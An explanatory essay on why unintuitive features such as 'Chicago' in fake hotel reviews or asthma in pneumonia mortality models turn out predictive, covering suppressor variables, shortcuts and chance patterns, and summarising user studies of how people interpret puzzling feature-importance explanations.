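Readers can often tell from the surrounding words why "problems" is predictive, but not why "Chicago" is. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained classifiers ten times on the 1,600 Chicago hotel reviews that Lai and Tan had used, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. "Chicago" was among the 14 words that predicted "deceptive" every time, while "street", "river" and "Michigan" were among the 16 that predicted "genuine".

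The suggested reason "Chicago" signals a fake review is that people who write fake reviews tend to repeat the hotel's full name, which often includes the city, as an advertisement would. People who stayed there are more likely to mention the street or the river nearby. A general habit of mentioning places wouldn't explain the difference, because "Michigan" is also a place name. If so, a different word should signal fake reviews of hotels in another city.

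The researchers checked this on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, half of them deceptive. City names were again among the strongest signs of deception in a classifier trained on those reviews. This is the best evidence for the name-dropping account, because it tests a prediction that people would not have made from the word "Chicago" alone.

They also tested whether classifiers trained on the Chicago reviews would work in the other cities. One classifier used single words, another used nine scores, and a third used both. Each score measured how well a review matched a general pattern, such as the use of generic terms and prominent place or brand names. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

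| Features | Fake reviews caught (of 240) | Genuine reviews wrongly flagged (of 240) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 143 | 28 | 74.0% |
| Patterns | 206 | 102 | 71.7% |
| Both | 160 | 26 | 77.9% |

Adding the patterns to the words helped, so at least some of the patterns carry over to other cities. The patterns alone did not clearly beat the words. They caught many more fakes but also flagged far more genuine reviews as fake, so their accuracy was slightly lower. Qu and colleagues still count this as an improvement because the F1 score rose from 0.70 to 0.75. Since the classifier used all nine patterns at once, the gain can't be credited to name-dropping in particular.

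A larger doubt arises because researchers paid crowdworkers to write the fake reviews in both collections. Someone inventing a stay at a named hotel may repeat the name because it is the only fact they have. A manager faking reviews of his own hotel knows the street and the nearby river, and might write quite differently. Finding the pattern in three more cities doesn't resolve this doubt, because the fake reviews there were produced in much the same way.

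### A hidden step between the feature and the outcome

In the best-known example, a US research project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their risk of dying fell below that of the general population.

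Invented numbers show how this can happen even if asthma doubles the risk at each level of care:

| | With intensive care | Without it | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 9 of 90 die (10%) | 3 of 10 die (30%) | 12 of 100 die (12%) |
| No asthma | 5 of 100 die (5%) | 135 of 900 die (15%) | 140 of 1,000 die (14%) |

A model with no record of the care can learn only from the last column, where asthma looks protective. This pattern correctly predicts who will die under the existing treatment policy, but it is dangerous to use for deciding who can safely stay at home, because sending patients with asthma home would move them to the middle column.

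The project's most accurate model was a neural network that nobody could interpret. The team assumed it had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that, but they didn't know what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients. In that model, asthma also lowered the predicted risk, but anyone could see the coefficient and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable but more accurate model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 11% of whom had died. It was a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, effects the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also get care earlier and get more of it, but they call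 for further investigation before anyone edits those terms.

### How good is the evidence about asthma?

None of the 46 features in these records describes the treatment a patient received, so the model can't be used to confirm that care explains the asthma pattern. That explanation came from doctors. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they said the rule was probably a true pattern and suggested that people with asthma also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) presents the extra treatment as a fact, while *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls it a possible reason for the pattern.

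Other data suggest that admission to intensive care may be only part of the explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied 2,469 patients already in intensive care with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 34.4% of those without asthma had died, compared with 21.6% of those with stable asthma. After adjustment for age, severity and other illnesses, the death rate at any given time was still about 35% lower with stable asthma (95% confidence interval 3% to 56%). The 17 patients who were having an acute asthma attack did no better than patients without asthma.

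Huang and colleagues favour a biological explanation, in which some of the immune responses behind asthma also help the body fight infection. But their study doesn't rule out an effect of care, because doctors may send patients with asthma to intensive care when they are less ill, and adjusting for severity may not fully account for this. The study also concerns sepsis and included only 125 patients with stable asthma. *Impact of chronic respiratory diseases on re-intubation rate in critically ill patients* also found lower mortality among intensive care patients with asthma, and lists early admission, milder disease and a quick response to treatment as reasons other researchers have proposed.

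Pneumonia patients with asthma don't always do better than others. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) found that their outcomes were similar to those of the general population. Of the 4,079 patients in the study, 139 had asthma, and they were younger on average (57 against 66). Their youth could therefore hide a harmful effect of asthma in a simple comparison. Age is a less likely explanation for the pattern in the 2015 model, which has a separate term for it.

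The usual explanation for the asthma result is therefore plausible but unproven, even though people often cite it as the standard example of a puzzling feature with a known reason. It is still a good reason for caution, because a hospital doesn't need to know exactly why patients with asthma survived under intensive care to see that it shouldn't use this model to send them home.

### Weights that depend on the other features

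A coefficient describes what a feature adds when the other features stay the same, so it can have the opposite sign from the feature's own correlation with the label. Suppose, again with invented counts, that "problems" occurs in 10 of 100 positive reviews and 15 of 100 negative ones, and that "returned" occurs in 12 of those 15 negative reviews and nowhere else. Of the reviews with "problems", 60% are negative. But among the reviews without "returned", "problems" occurs in 10 positive reviews and 3 negative ones, so a model that uses both words can give "problems" a positive coefficient.

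Correlated features can also make each other look unimportant. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes this problem in brain imaging, where researchers try to predict what a person is seeing or doing from activity in small volumes of the brain called voxels. A model may give an informative voxel a weight of zero because other voxels are enough to make the prediction. This is especially likely when the training method favours models with few non-zero weights.

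The opposite can also happen, when a feature with no information about the label gets a large weight. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Suppose a blood test x₁ measures the signal that separates sick patients (+1) from healthy ones (−1), plus some noise. Another measurement, x₂, picks up only the noise:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Here are four patients, two with noise of +2 and two with noise of −2:

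| Patient | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, noise +2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Healthy, noise +2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sick, noise −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Healthy, noise −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

No cut-off on x₁ separates the sick from the healthy, and x₂ has the same values in both groups, but x₁ − x₂ separates them perfectly. The best linear model therefore gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight of x₁, although x₂ is unrelated to the disease. If x₂ contained the noise at only half strength, its weight would have to be −2, twice the size of the weight of x₁, which contains the signal. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses a general version of this example to argue that even linear models are not easy to interpret.

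Something similar could easily happen in medicine. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model needs a patient's age to determine whether her blood pressure is unusually high. A feature importance chart would show age as important, and most readers would conclude that the disease is more common at some ages than at others. A model may need a patient's sex for the same reason, if the normal level of a blood marker differs between men and women.

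Permutation importance doesn't solve the problem. With the noise above, in a large sample, shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 8 and shuffling x₁ raises it to 10, so the suppressor looks almost as important as the real signal. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same kind of result for permutation importance and for the removal test of faithfulness. Both methods correctly show that the model relies on x₂, but it is a mistake to read that importance as a link between x₂ and the disease.

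Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models in 2014. Instead of the weight of each feature, one reports how the feature varies together with the model's output f(x):

score of feature j = Cov(x_j, f(x))

In the example, the model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ equals the signal. x₂ contains only noise, which is unrelated to the signal, so it scores exactly zero, while x₁ scores the variance of the signal, which is 1. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that in linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups, these scores remove the influence of suppressors completely. But a zero for x₂ means only that x₂ has no link to the disease by itself, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model would work without it.

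### Shortcuts and chance patterns

Some features predict the label only because of how somebody collected the data. "Posting", which came from the message headers, says nothing about how atheists write. Qu and colleagues mention "host" as another such word. (An image classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them also relies on a shortcut.)

Medical records reflect how people filled them in. In the pneumonia data, most patients have a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test of kidney function, because the records use 0 when nobody ordered the test or the result was assumed to be normal. The model of Caruana and colleagues treats this 0 as a sign of low risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. For heart rate, 91% of patients have a value of 0 and nobody has a value between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever recorded the data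 entered every normal heart rate as 0.

The missing blood test shows that a shortcut can be useful. A doctor's decision not to order a test contains real information about the patient, and the model can use it as long as doctors keep deciding the same way. If the hospital began testing everyone, the information would disappear.

Other patterns arise by chance. If a word has nothing to do with the label and occurs in five reviews, the probability that all five have the same label is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. Among 1,600 such words, about 100 would look like perfect predictors. A model that relies on them is overfitting, meaning it has learned coincidences in the training data that won't recur. The danger is much smaller with 200,000 reviews than with 1,600.

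It can be hard to tell chance from a real pattern even in a large dataset, because some parts of it may contain few cases. In the pneumonia model, risk rises with age but appears to drop above 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting, since very few patients were 95 or older, but they also mention that people who reach such an age may be unusually robust. They think a small jump in risk at 67 may be real, perhaps because retirement changed people's activity or health insurance. Another jump at 86 might reflect less treatment for very old patients, or it might be an artefact.

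### Features that people don't recognise

A feature can also puzzle people because they don't know what it is. People know the word "problems" and expect it to mean the opposite, but someone who reads that "Gtp" was important for predicting whether a person smokes has no expectations about it unless she knows that it is a liver enzyme.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tried from the start to avoid features that puzzle people. They used a questionnaire from *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025). About 30 people rated each feature in two datasets, one for predicting which customers would leave a telephone company and one for predicting who smokes. Higher ratings mean a feature is easier to understand.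 The average ratings ranged from 3.52 to 4.52 for the telephone data and from 2.94 to 4.00 for the smoking data, though the two sets of ratings are not strictly comparable because different people rated each dataset. Even "hearing (right)" got a fairly low rating, which the researchers think may be due to its unit of measurement.

They then trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable features from a slightly longer list of informative ones. For smoking, this replaced Gtp and serum creatinine with age and weight. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on smokers and on non-smokers, hardly changed (75.5% against 75.4%). A model with all 24 medical features had averaged 83.1%, so most of the lost accuracy came from limiting the explanation to five features rather than from choosing understandable ones.

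When people compared two explanations side by side, they said they better understood the one with the more understandable features in 200 of 300 comparisons for the medical data and 185 of 300 for the telephone data. When they rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, the differences were only 0.08 and 1.03 points, and neither was significant. Rossberg and colleagues call the results a strong indication that their method works. The results show a preference, but the study didn't test whether people understood either explanation correctly.

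Familiar features can still be unintuitive. Both smoking models used height, which everyone understands, but few people could say why it would help to predict smoking. Replacing Gtp with weight gives readers a term they know, but it doesn't explain why weight would help to predict smoking.

### When to trust the model and when to repair it

"Problems", "fit" and "minutes" can stay in the model, as long as it judges the kind of product it was trained on. A developer who removed them because they look wrong would make the classifier worse. Removing a suppressor, such as age in the blood pressure example, would also make the model worse, although a doctor should not tell patients that their age is what puts them at risk. "Chicago" is useful for hotels in Chicago, but for other cities the developer should look for a feature that captures the name-dropping. The developer should remove "posting",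 because a classifier of religious views should not depend on message headers.

Whether a model should use the asthma pattern depends on its purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting costs should keep the pattern, since patients with asthma do survive more often under current care. A hospital deciding whom to admit should not use it. The coefficient and the data are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from an explanation of the model which use is safe.

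Caruana advises against repairing the model by deleting asthma from the data. Other features in the pneumonia records, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, could partly take its place, and the pattern would then be harder to see. He prefers to keep the feature and edit its weight. According to *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a physician who edited such a model gave patients with asthma an average risk. This choice is cautious because, although their risk should arguably be above average, the old records can't show by how much.

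*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding the missing information to the data instead. A model retrained with a record of who received intensive treatment would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk, as it does in each column of the invented table. But at the time of admission, nobody knows what treatment a patient will get, so the hospital would have to use the model to predict what would happen without intensive care. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* warns that simply including a treatment variable may not be enough, because treatment can be a step on the way to the outcome.

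### Tests that tell the causes apart

The chart can't show which of these causes applies, so someone has to test the feature. The table below lists the expected results of three common tests.

| Cause | New data from the same source | Data from another source | Retraining without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected usage ("problems") | Still predicts | Depends on how people there use the word | Less accurate |
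| Wider pattern ("Chicago") | Still predicts | The word fails, but the pattern may hold | Less accurate |
| Hidden step (asthma) | Still predicts | Depends on how patients there are treated | Less accurate |
| Suppressor (age) | Still predicts | Depends on whether the noise is the same | Less accurate |
| Shortcut ("Posting") | Still predicts | Fails | Less accurate |
| Chance | Fails | Fails | No real loss |
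| Unfamiliar feature ("Gtp") | Still predicts | Probably still predicts | Less accurate |

Held-out data, which developers set aside before training, come from the same source as the training data, so testing on them exposes chance patterns and little else. Qu and colleagues require an unintuitive feature to work on new data too, which is therefore a good safeguard against overfitting. This requirement would not have excluded a shortcut, though, because a word like "Posting" works just as well on held-out messages with the same headers.

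Training repeatedly on parts of the same data is a weaker check than it may seem. "Chicago" was predictive in all ten training runs, but any two runs shared about eight ninths of their reviews, so the results were far from ten independent confirmations.

The best protection against shortcuts is to test on data from another source that lacks the suspected flaw. Atheist and Christian web pages, which have no message headers, would be a fair test of "Posting". The hotel reviews from three other cities were a fair test of whether the word "Chicago" matters beyond Chicago, but not of whether paid writers differ from real fraudsters. A feature that fails on new data may still be sound. For example, "minutes" is a good feature for car parts, but it would indicate the wrong class if we tested the car-parts classifier on pet products.

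Retraining a model without a feature, which researchers call ablation, shows whether the model depends on it. Qu and colleagues used this test to choose the words for their experiment on people, keeping a word only if the classifier became significantly worse without it. The test doesn't show why a feature helps, so suppressors and shortcuts pass it as easily as "problems" does. It can also miss a good feature. If "refund" and "returned" always occur together, removing just one of them doesn't make the classifier worse.

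Deleting "Posting" from a message and running the model again shows that the model relies on the word, which the importance score had already suggested. To learn why a feature predicts the outcome, researchers have to change something in the world that produced the data. For hotel reviews, they could do this fairly easily by paying both guests and people who had never visited to review the same hotels under the same instructions. If only the people who had never visited kept repeating the hotel's name, payment could not be the reason, because both groups were paid.

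The decisive experiment for asthma would withhold intensive care from randomly chosen patients, which would be unethical. Caruana and colleagues say this is why machine learning in medicine usually has to rely on existing data. Researchers could compare hospitals that treat asthma differently, but those hospitals would also differ in their patients and staff. Even proof that intensive care saves patients with asthma would not show that it explains the whole difference in the old records, since earlier visits to the doctor or a stronger immune response might also have contributed.

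## What do people do when an important feature makes no sense to them?

Someone who sees a puzzling highlight usually has no new data to test it on and no time to retrain the model. Researchers have instead seen people play the highlight down, make up a reason for it, take it as advice, follow the model anyway, ask for something else, or conclude, sometimes correctly, that the model is broken.

### Playing down what looks wrong

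In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) deliberately made highlights puzzling by colouring words at random. They showed 50 people on Mechanical Turk 150 short sentences from online reviews and presented the colours as a model's explanation of its sentiment predictions. For one word in each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model. Darker red meant more important, so they could answer from the colour alone, without having any opinion about the word.

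Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings than mildly positive words in the same colour. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants partly answered an easier question (what would matter to me?) instead of the hard one (what mattered to the model?). One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they were unsure why a full stop would be important. A reader who treats "Posting" this way would underestimate the importance of a word that should worry her.

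The effect of a word's meaning did not reappear when 60 other people saw real scores from integrated gradients. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because 3,000 of those ratings were for ordinary highlights, compared with 7,500 in the first experiment. Word length distorted the ratings in both experiments and in a German one. In the first experiment, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Replacing the colours with bars removed the effect of length.

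How important a word seems also depends on how its neighbours are coloured. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. With random colours, a darker "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a darker neighbour from outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With SHAP values, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead. Because the results differed, Jacovi and colleagues claim only that such an influence exists. In "no problems", a reader's impression of "problems" may therefore depend on how dark "no" is, although each word has its own score.

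### Inventing a reason

Professionals also explain away what they see. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had deliberately changed the ages of 10% of the people above that income to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model's predictions therefore jumped at age 38.

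Only four of the 11 participants expressed confusion or suspicion when asked about age and income. One said that age 38 seemed to have the highest positive influence and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP and gave the highest possible confidence rating. But the test used the same tampered data, so it could not confirm that the pattern was real.

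There were six issues to find, such as three different names for federal employees. Participants found 2.5 of the six on average, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared as the most important and vice versa. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to write down a suspicion or to say that the model was unready for use. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants leaned towards deploying the model.

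Some of them wrote stories to justify this. One, who had seen a rearranged chart, wrote that being white, married and college-educated with a full-time private-sector job indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". Another, who had seen a correct chart, thought the model was right to predict higher earnings for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit. That may be true, but people could write an equally satisfying story for a wrong chart, so how easily they find a story is no evidence that it's true.

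The survey may exaggerate the problem a little. Participants could not explore the data, so those with doubts could not investigate them, and approving a poor model had no bad consequences. More experienced data scientists were also less easily misled by the rearranged charts.

### Reading the score as a cause

When people invent a reason for a feature's importance, they often assume that the feature brings about the outcome. Users have a practical motive for reading explanations this way. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a study in which 32 people without technical training helped design explanations, lists improving the predicted outcome among users' goals. One example is a house seller who uses an explanation to raise the value of her property. This can work only if changing the features would change the price.

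In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether explanations change what people believe about real-world causes. They asked 93 people to advise Tom, a friend who wanted a higher salary. An AI had supposedly predicted that he earned less than £30,000. One group also read a counterfactual explanation for each of nine features, some of them silly. For instance, they read that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

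Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with the feature to earn more and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to increase his salary. People who had read the counterfactuals recommended acting on the features more strongly than people who had seen only the prediction (p < 0.001), but their ratings of the features as predictors of salary were not significantly higher (p = 0.36). The explanations seem to have made the features look more like causes without making them look more informative.

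The effect was fairly small, and it did not appear for having an advanced degree or working in the right sector, which people already considered causes. In a second experiment with 271 people, some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the features might not cause higher salaries. The note weakened the recommendations of people who had read the counterfactuals (p = 0.01). Their recommendations were then no longer significantly stronger than those of people who had seen only the prediction.

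These results may not apply to importance scores, because people often use counterfactual sentences to talk about causes, and a bar chart contains none. The closest comparison is the group that knew the AI's prediction and the features it used, but had no explanation. In the first experiment, this group's recommendations did not differ significantly from those of people who had heard nothing about an AI (p = 0.74), but in the second they did (p = 0.02). An experiment with actual bar charts would settle the matter. Meanwhile, a note like the one Tešić and Hahn used is easy to add.

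### Following the model anyway, or overruling it

A puzzling feature could also make people distrust the prediction. Chen, Liao and colleagues studied when this happens in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), asking 26 people to think aloud as they judged cases. Half predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone and later judged the same cases with an AI's prediction and an explanation.

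For eight of the cases, the explanation was a bar chart or highlights from LIME. For the other eight, it was the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the correct answer. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong.

| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone, on these cases | 62.5% | 62.5% |
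| People with the AI and feature importance | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with the AI and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

The participants overruled the AI on three kinds of grounds:

- **Intuition about the answer.** One participant knew that some truck drivers are paid well and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- **Intuition about the features.** Participants looked for weights they disagreed with, or for information the AI had missed, such as the word "adjunct" before "clinical lecturer".
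- **Intuition about the AI's limits.** Some discounted predictions when the explanation gave a high weight to gender. With similar cases, most participants noticed when the AI had been wrong about those cases.

A feature that makes no sense gives people the second kind of reason, but they did not always act on it. For 17 biographies with highlights, the AI was wrong and the participant had been right on their own. Participants gave up their correct answer in ten of these cases. In four of the ten, they accepted the prediction even though they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less", even when the words were uninformative.

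Disagreement with a feature also led some people to give up correct answers. Across both tasks, participants who saw feature importance made 95 decisions in which they and the AI had both been right at first. In six of these, they switched to a wrong answer, mainly because they objected to something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. Nobody switched in the 88 comparable decisions where the explanation showed similar cases instead.

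When the AI was wrong, people with feature importance explanations were less accurate than they had been without AI. Chen and colleagues count this as overreliance caused by the explanations, but no group saw the prediction without an explanation, so the prediction itself may have caused it. Comparing the two kinds of explanation is fairer. When participants had been right and the AI wrong, they kept their answer 13 of 31 times with feature importance and 24 of 38 times with similar cases. With similar cases, their accuracy when the AI was wrong was about the same as it had been without AI.

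Chen and colleagues think similar cases helped because they interfere less with people's own judgement and let them learn new features. For example, one participant recognised an organisation from a similar biography as a book club and correctly switched from "psychologist" to "teacher". A simpler reason is that the similar cases came with correct answers, which gave participants new evidence. Guo and colleagues proved that an importance score adds no evidence beyond the input and the prediction. But participants must have done more than copy the answers they saw, since copying the answer of the most similar case would have been right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for biographies.

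These numbers are tentative because the study had only 26 participants, most of whom knew machine learning well. Chen and colleagues call the numbers exploratory and cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature importance. The think-aloud comments are more valuable because they show that people can recognise a highlight as meaningless and still defer to the model. An experiment that recorded only decisions would have missed this.

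### Asking for a different explanation

People may want something other than importance scores when a model surprises them. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, researchers described situations with an automatic text classifier to participants and asked what kind of explanation they would like. When the output matched their expectations, most participants wanted no explanation. The rest preferred to know which features of the text had led to the output, which is what a feature importance explanation provides.

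When the output was unexpected, participants who chose from a list agreed less about which explanation they preferred than they had for expected outputs. Those who answered in their own words slightly favoured an account of how the system's internal workings had produced the output. Designers who offer only feature importance are therefore most helpful when the output is expected, which is when people have the least need for an explanation.

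This study examined preferences about unexpected outputs, which are different from unexpected features. A classifier can call a happy review "positive", as everyone expects, and still puzzle people by highlighting the word "problems". Explaining the classifier's internal workings probably wouldn't help much in that case, since a reader could follow every step of its formula and still be puzzled.

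Two of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues watched gave up on their tools for similar reasons. One objected that the tool was "a visualization" and offered no interpretation. The other could not see how SHAP had arrived at its values and decided that it showed little they couldn't work out alone. This participant no longer took the charts at face value and wanted to go back and check every answer.

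### Finding a fault

Sometimes an important feature makes no sense because the model is bad, and the feature can help people discover this. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to recognise snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

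| | Before seeing explanations | After seeing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations showed the patches of each photograph that LIME had identified as important. They clearly drew attention to the snow, though some of the change may come from seeing the same ten photographs and answering the same questions a second time. No group repeated the task without explanations. Almost half of the students had already worked out the fault from the errors alone.

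Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people without such training, using the posts about atheism and Christianity. They compared the classifier that relied on words like "Posting" with one trained after they had removed many such words by hand. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but much less accurate on web pages about the two subjects, which lack the message headers (57.3% against 69.0%). A hundred people on Mechanical Turk saw explanations for both classifiers and tried to pick the one that would work better in the real world. With the best method of choosing which posts to show, 89% picked correctly.

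In another experiment, ten people marked words in the explanations that they thought the original classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without each person's words, then had other people repeat the process twice. The retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages, although the participants knew nothing about feature engineering.

They succeeded because most people can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, and in these data the words that looked out of place really were shortcuts. The same people might well remove "problems" from the product review classifier, which would make it worse. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that removing odd-looking words can repair a model full of shortcuts, but they did not test how this affects a sound one.

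### Faults that nobody suspects

Snow is easy to see, and a careful reader might suspect it even without an explanation. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations also reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of. They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They trained other models on images with stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images made it predict the associated class more than 85% of the time.

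Feature attribution could confirm that a model relied on the tag or the stripes if the person checking already suspected them and looked at images that contained them. It worked less well for the blur. A person who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it, and on those images the heatmaps of faulty and sound models were too similar to reveal the fault. The heatmaps also wrongly suggested that a sound model relied on a planted signal.

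Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog breed classifier. None of the three kinds of explanation helped people who had not been warned about shortcuts detect that the classifier relied on one. Among people who had been warned, heatmaps still did not help. The only kind that did measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as stripes, and it helped only when the shortcut was visible.

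The tasks were different, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the wolf experiment. The graduate students in that experiment saw two errors that suggested the classifier was using the snow, and the researchers asked them directly how it told the animals apart. The explanations they saw also showed whole patches of the photographs, which are easier to read than a heatmap of separate pixels. The wolf experiment is good evidence that explanations can help people confirm a visible fault when they have other clues to it, but it provides little evidence about whether people would find a fault without such clues.

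*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the conclusion. It argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to score the methods themselves. But even if an explanation contains traces of a shortcut, someone still has to notice them, and the participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues did not.

Experience does not reliably help people notice when an important feature makes no sense. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 experts and 11 novices in data science use SHAP on records of the Titanic's passengers. The novices tended to treat the charts as true and based explanations on them. One said passengers with expensive tickets were more likely to survive because they had safer surroundings and more lifeboats. The experts were more sceptical and often wrote their own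 code instead, for instance to plot the passengers' ages.

The experts sometimes blamed SHAP for faults in the data and the model. Several saw outputs that suggested the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers, which is the kind of fault an explanation should expose, but they trusted SHAP less as a result. Only two experts recognised where the fault lay and that SHAP had helped to reveal it.

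Novices also did slightly better on ten questions about the model and its explanations (80.9% versus 74.2%), apparently because they had studied the charts more closely. The groups were small, participants were all between 21 and 30, and Naqvi and colleagues sorted them mainly by their score on a test of AI knowledge. Data scientists with decades of experience might behave differently.

### When surprise is a useful signal

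How much a puzzling feature should worry someone depends on how many of the model's features are shortcuts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier has 100 important words, 40 of which are shortcuts, and that people are puzzled by 80% of the shortcuts and 10% of the other words. They would be puzzled by 32 shortcuts and 6 other words, so deleting every puzzling word would be a reasonable repair. If only 2 of the 100 words were shortcuts, they would be puzzled by one or two shortcuts and about 10 other words, and deleting them all would mostly do damage. People react to a puzzling word the same way in both cases, so they can't tell from their surprise which kind of model they have.

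A reader's surprise is also better evidence about the model when the reader knows how the features should relate to the outcome. Anyone can see that "Posting" is an odd reason to call a writer an atheist. Far fewer people know how satisfied customers describe car parts, so a reader's surprise at "fit" or "problems" reflects the reader's own ignorance at least as much as the model's quality.

An important feature that makes sense to people is weak evidence that the model is sound. If a website automatically added the word "complaint" to every one-star review, a classifier would rely on it, and the highlighted word would look sensible. But the word would not reliably identify one-star reviews from other sites. People would find the problem only by testing the classifier on those reviews or checking how the website stores its data.

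A puzzled reader should therefore look at the data, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with "Posting", before deleting the feature or explaining it away. In the income data, a simple count of high earners by age would have shown far too many 38-year-olds.

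## Can an explanation also say why a feature is predictive?

Researchers have automated part of the search for why a feature is predictive. Some tools collect the phrases in which a puzzling word occurs, and others use a language model to suggest a writing habit that might explain the word's importance. Both kinds have helped people in experiments, but it is harder to establish that the reasons they supply are true.

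### Interaction scores and hand-written rules

An interaction score measures how much two features do together beyond what each does alone. For two words, a simple version is

interaction = v(both words) − v(first word only) − v(second word only) + v(neither)

In the two-word model from the discussion of Shapley values, the interaction between "no" and "problems" is 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.45. Someone who sees that each word alone lowers the prediction, and that the pair adds 0.45 beyond their separate effects, can infer that the model treats "no problems" as praise. The other model in that discussion had the same Shapley values, but its interaction is 0.80 − 0.625 − 0.675 + 0.50 = 0, so the interaction differs between the two models even though the Shapley values don't.

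However, interaction scores can't explain the product review classifier. It adds up the log-odds of single words, so every interaction is exactly zero on that scale. The combination that explains "problems" exists in customers' sentences, but the classifier never learned it. Even when a model does combine words, 100 words form 4,950 pairs, and someone has to decide which ones to show. No particular pair explains "Chicago" either.

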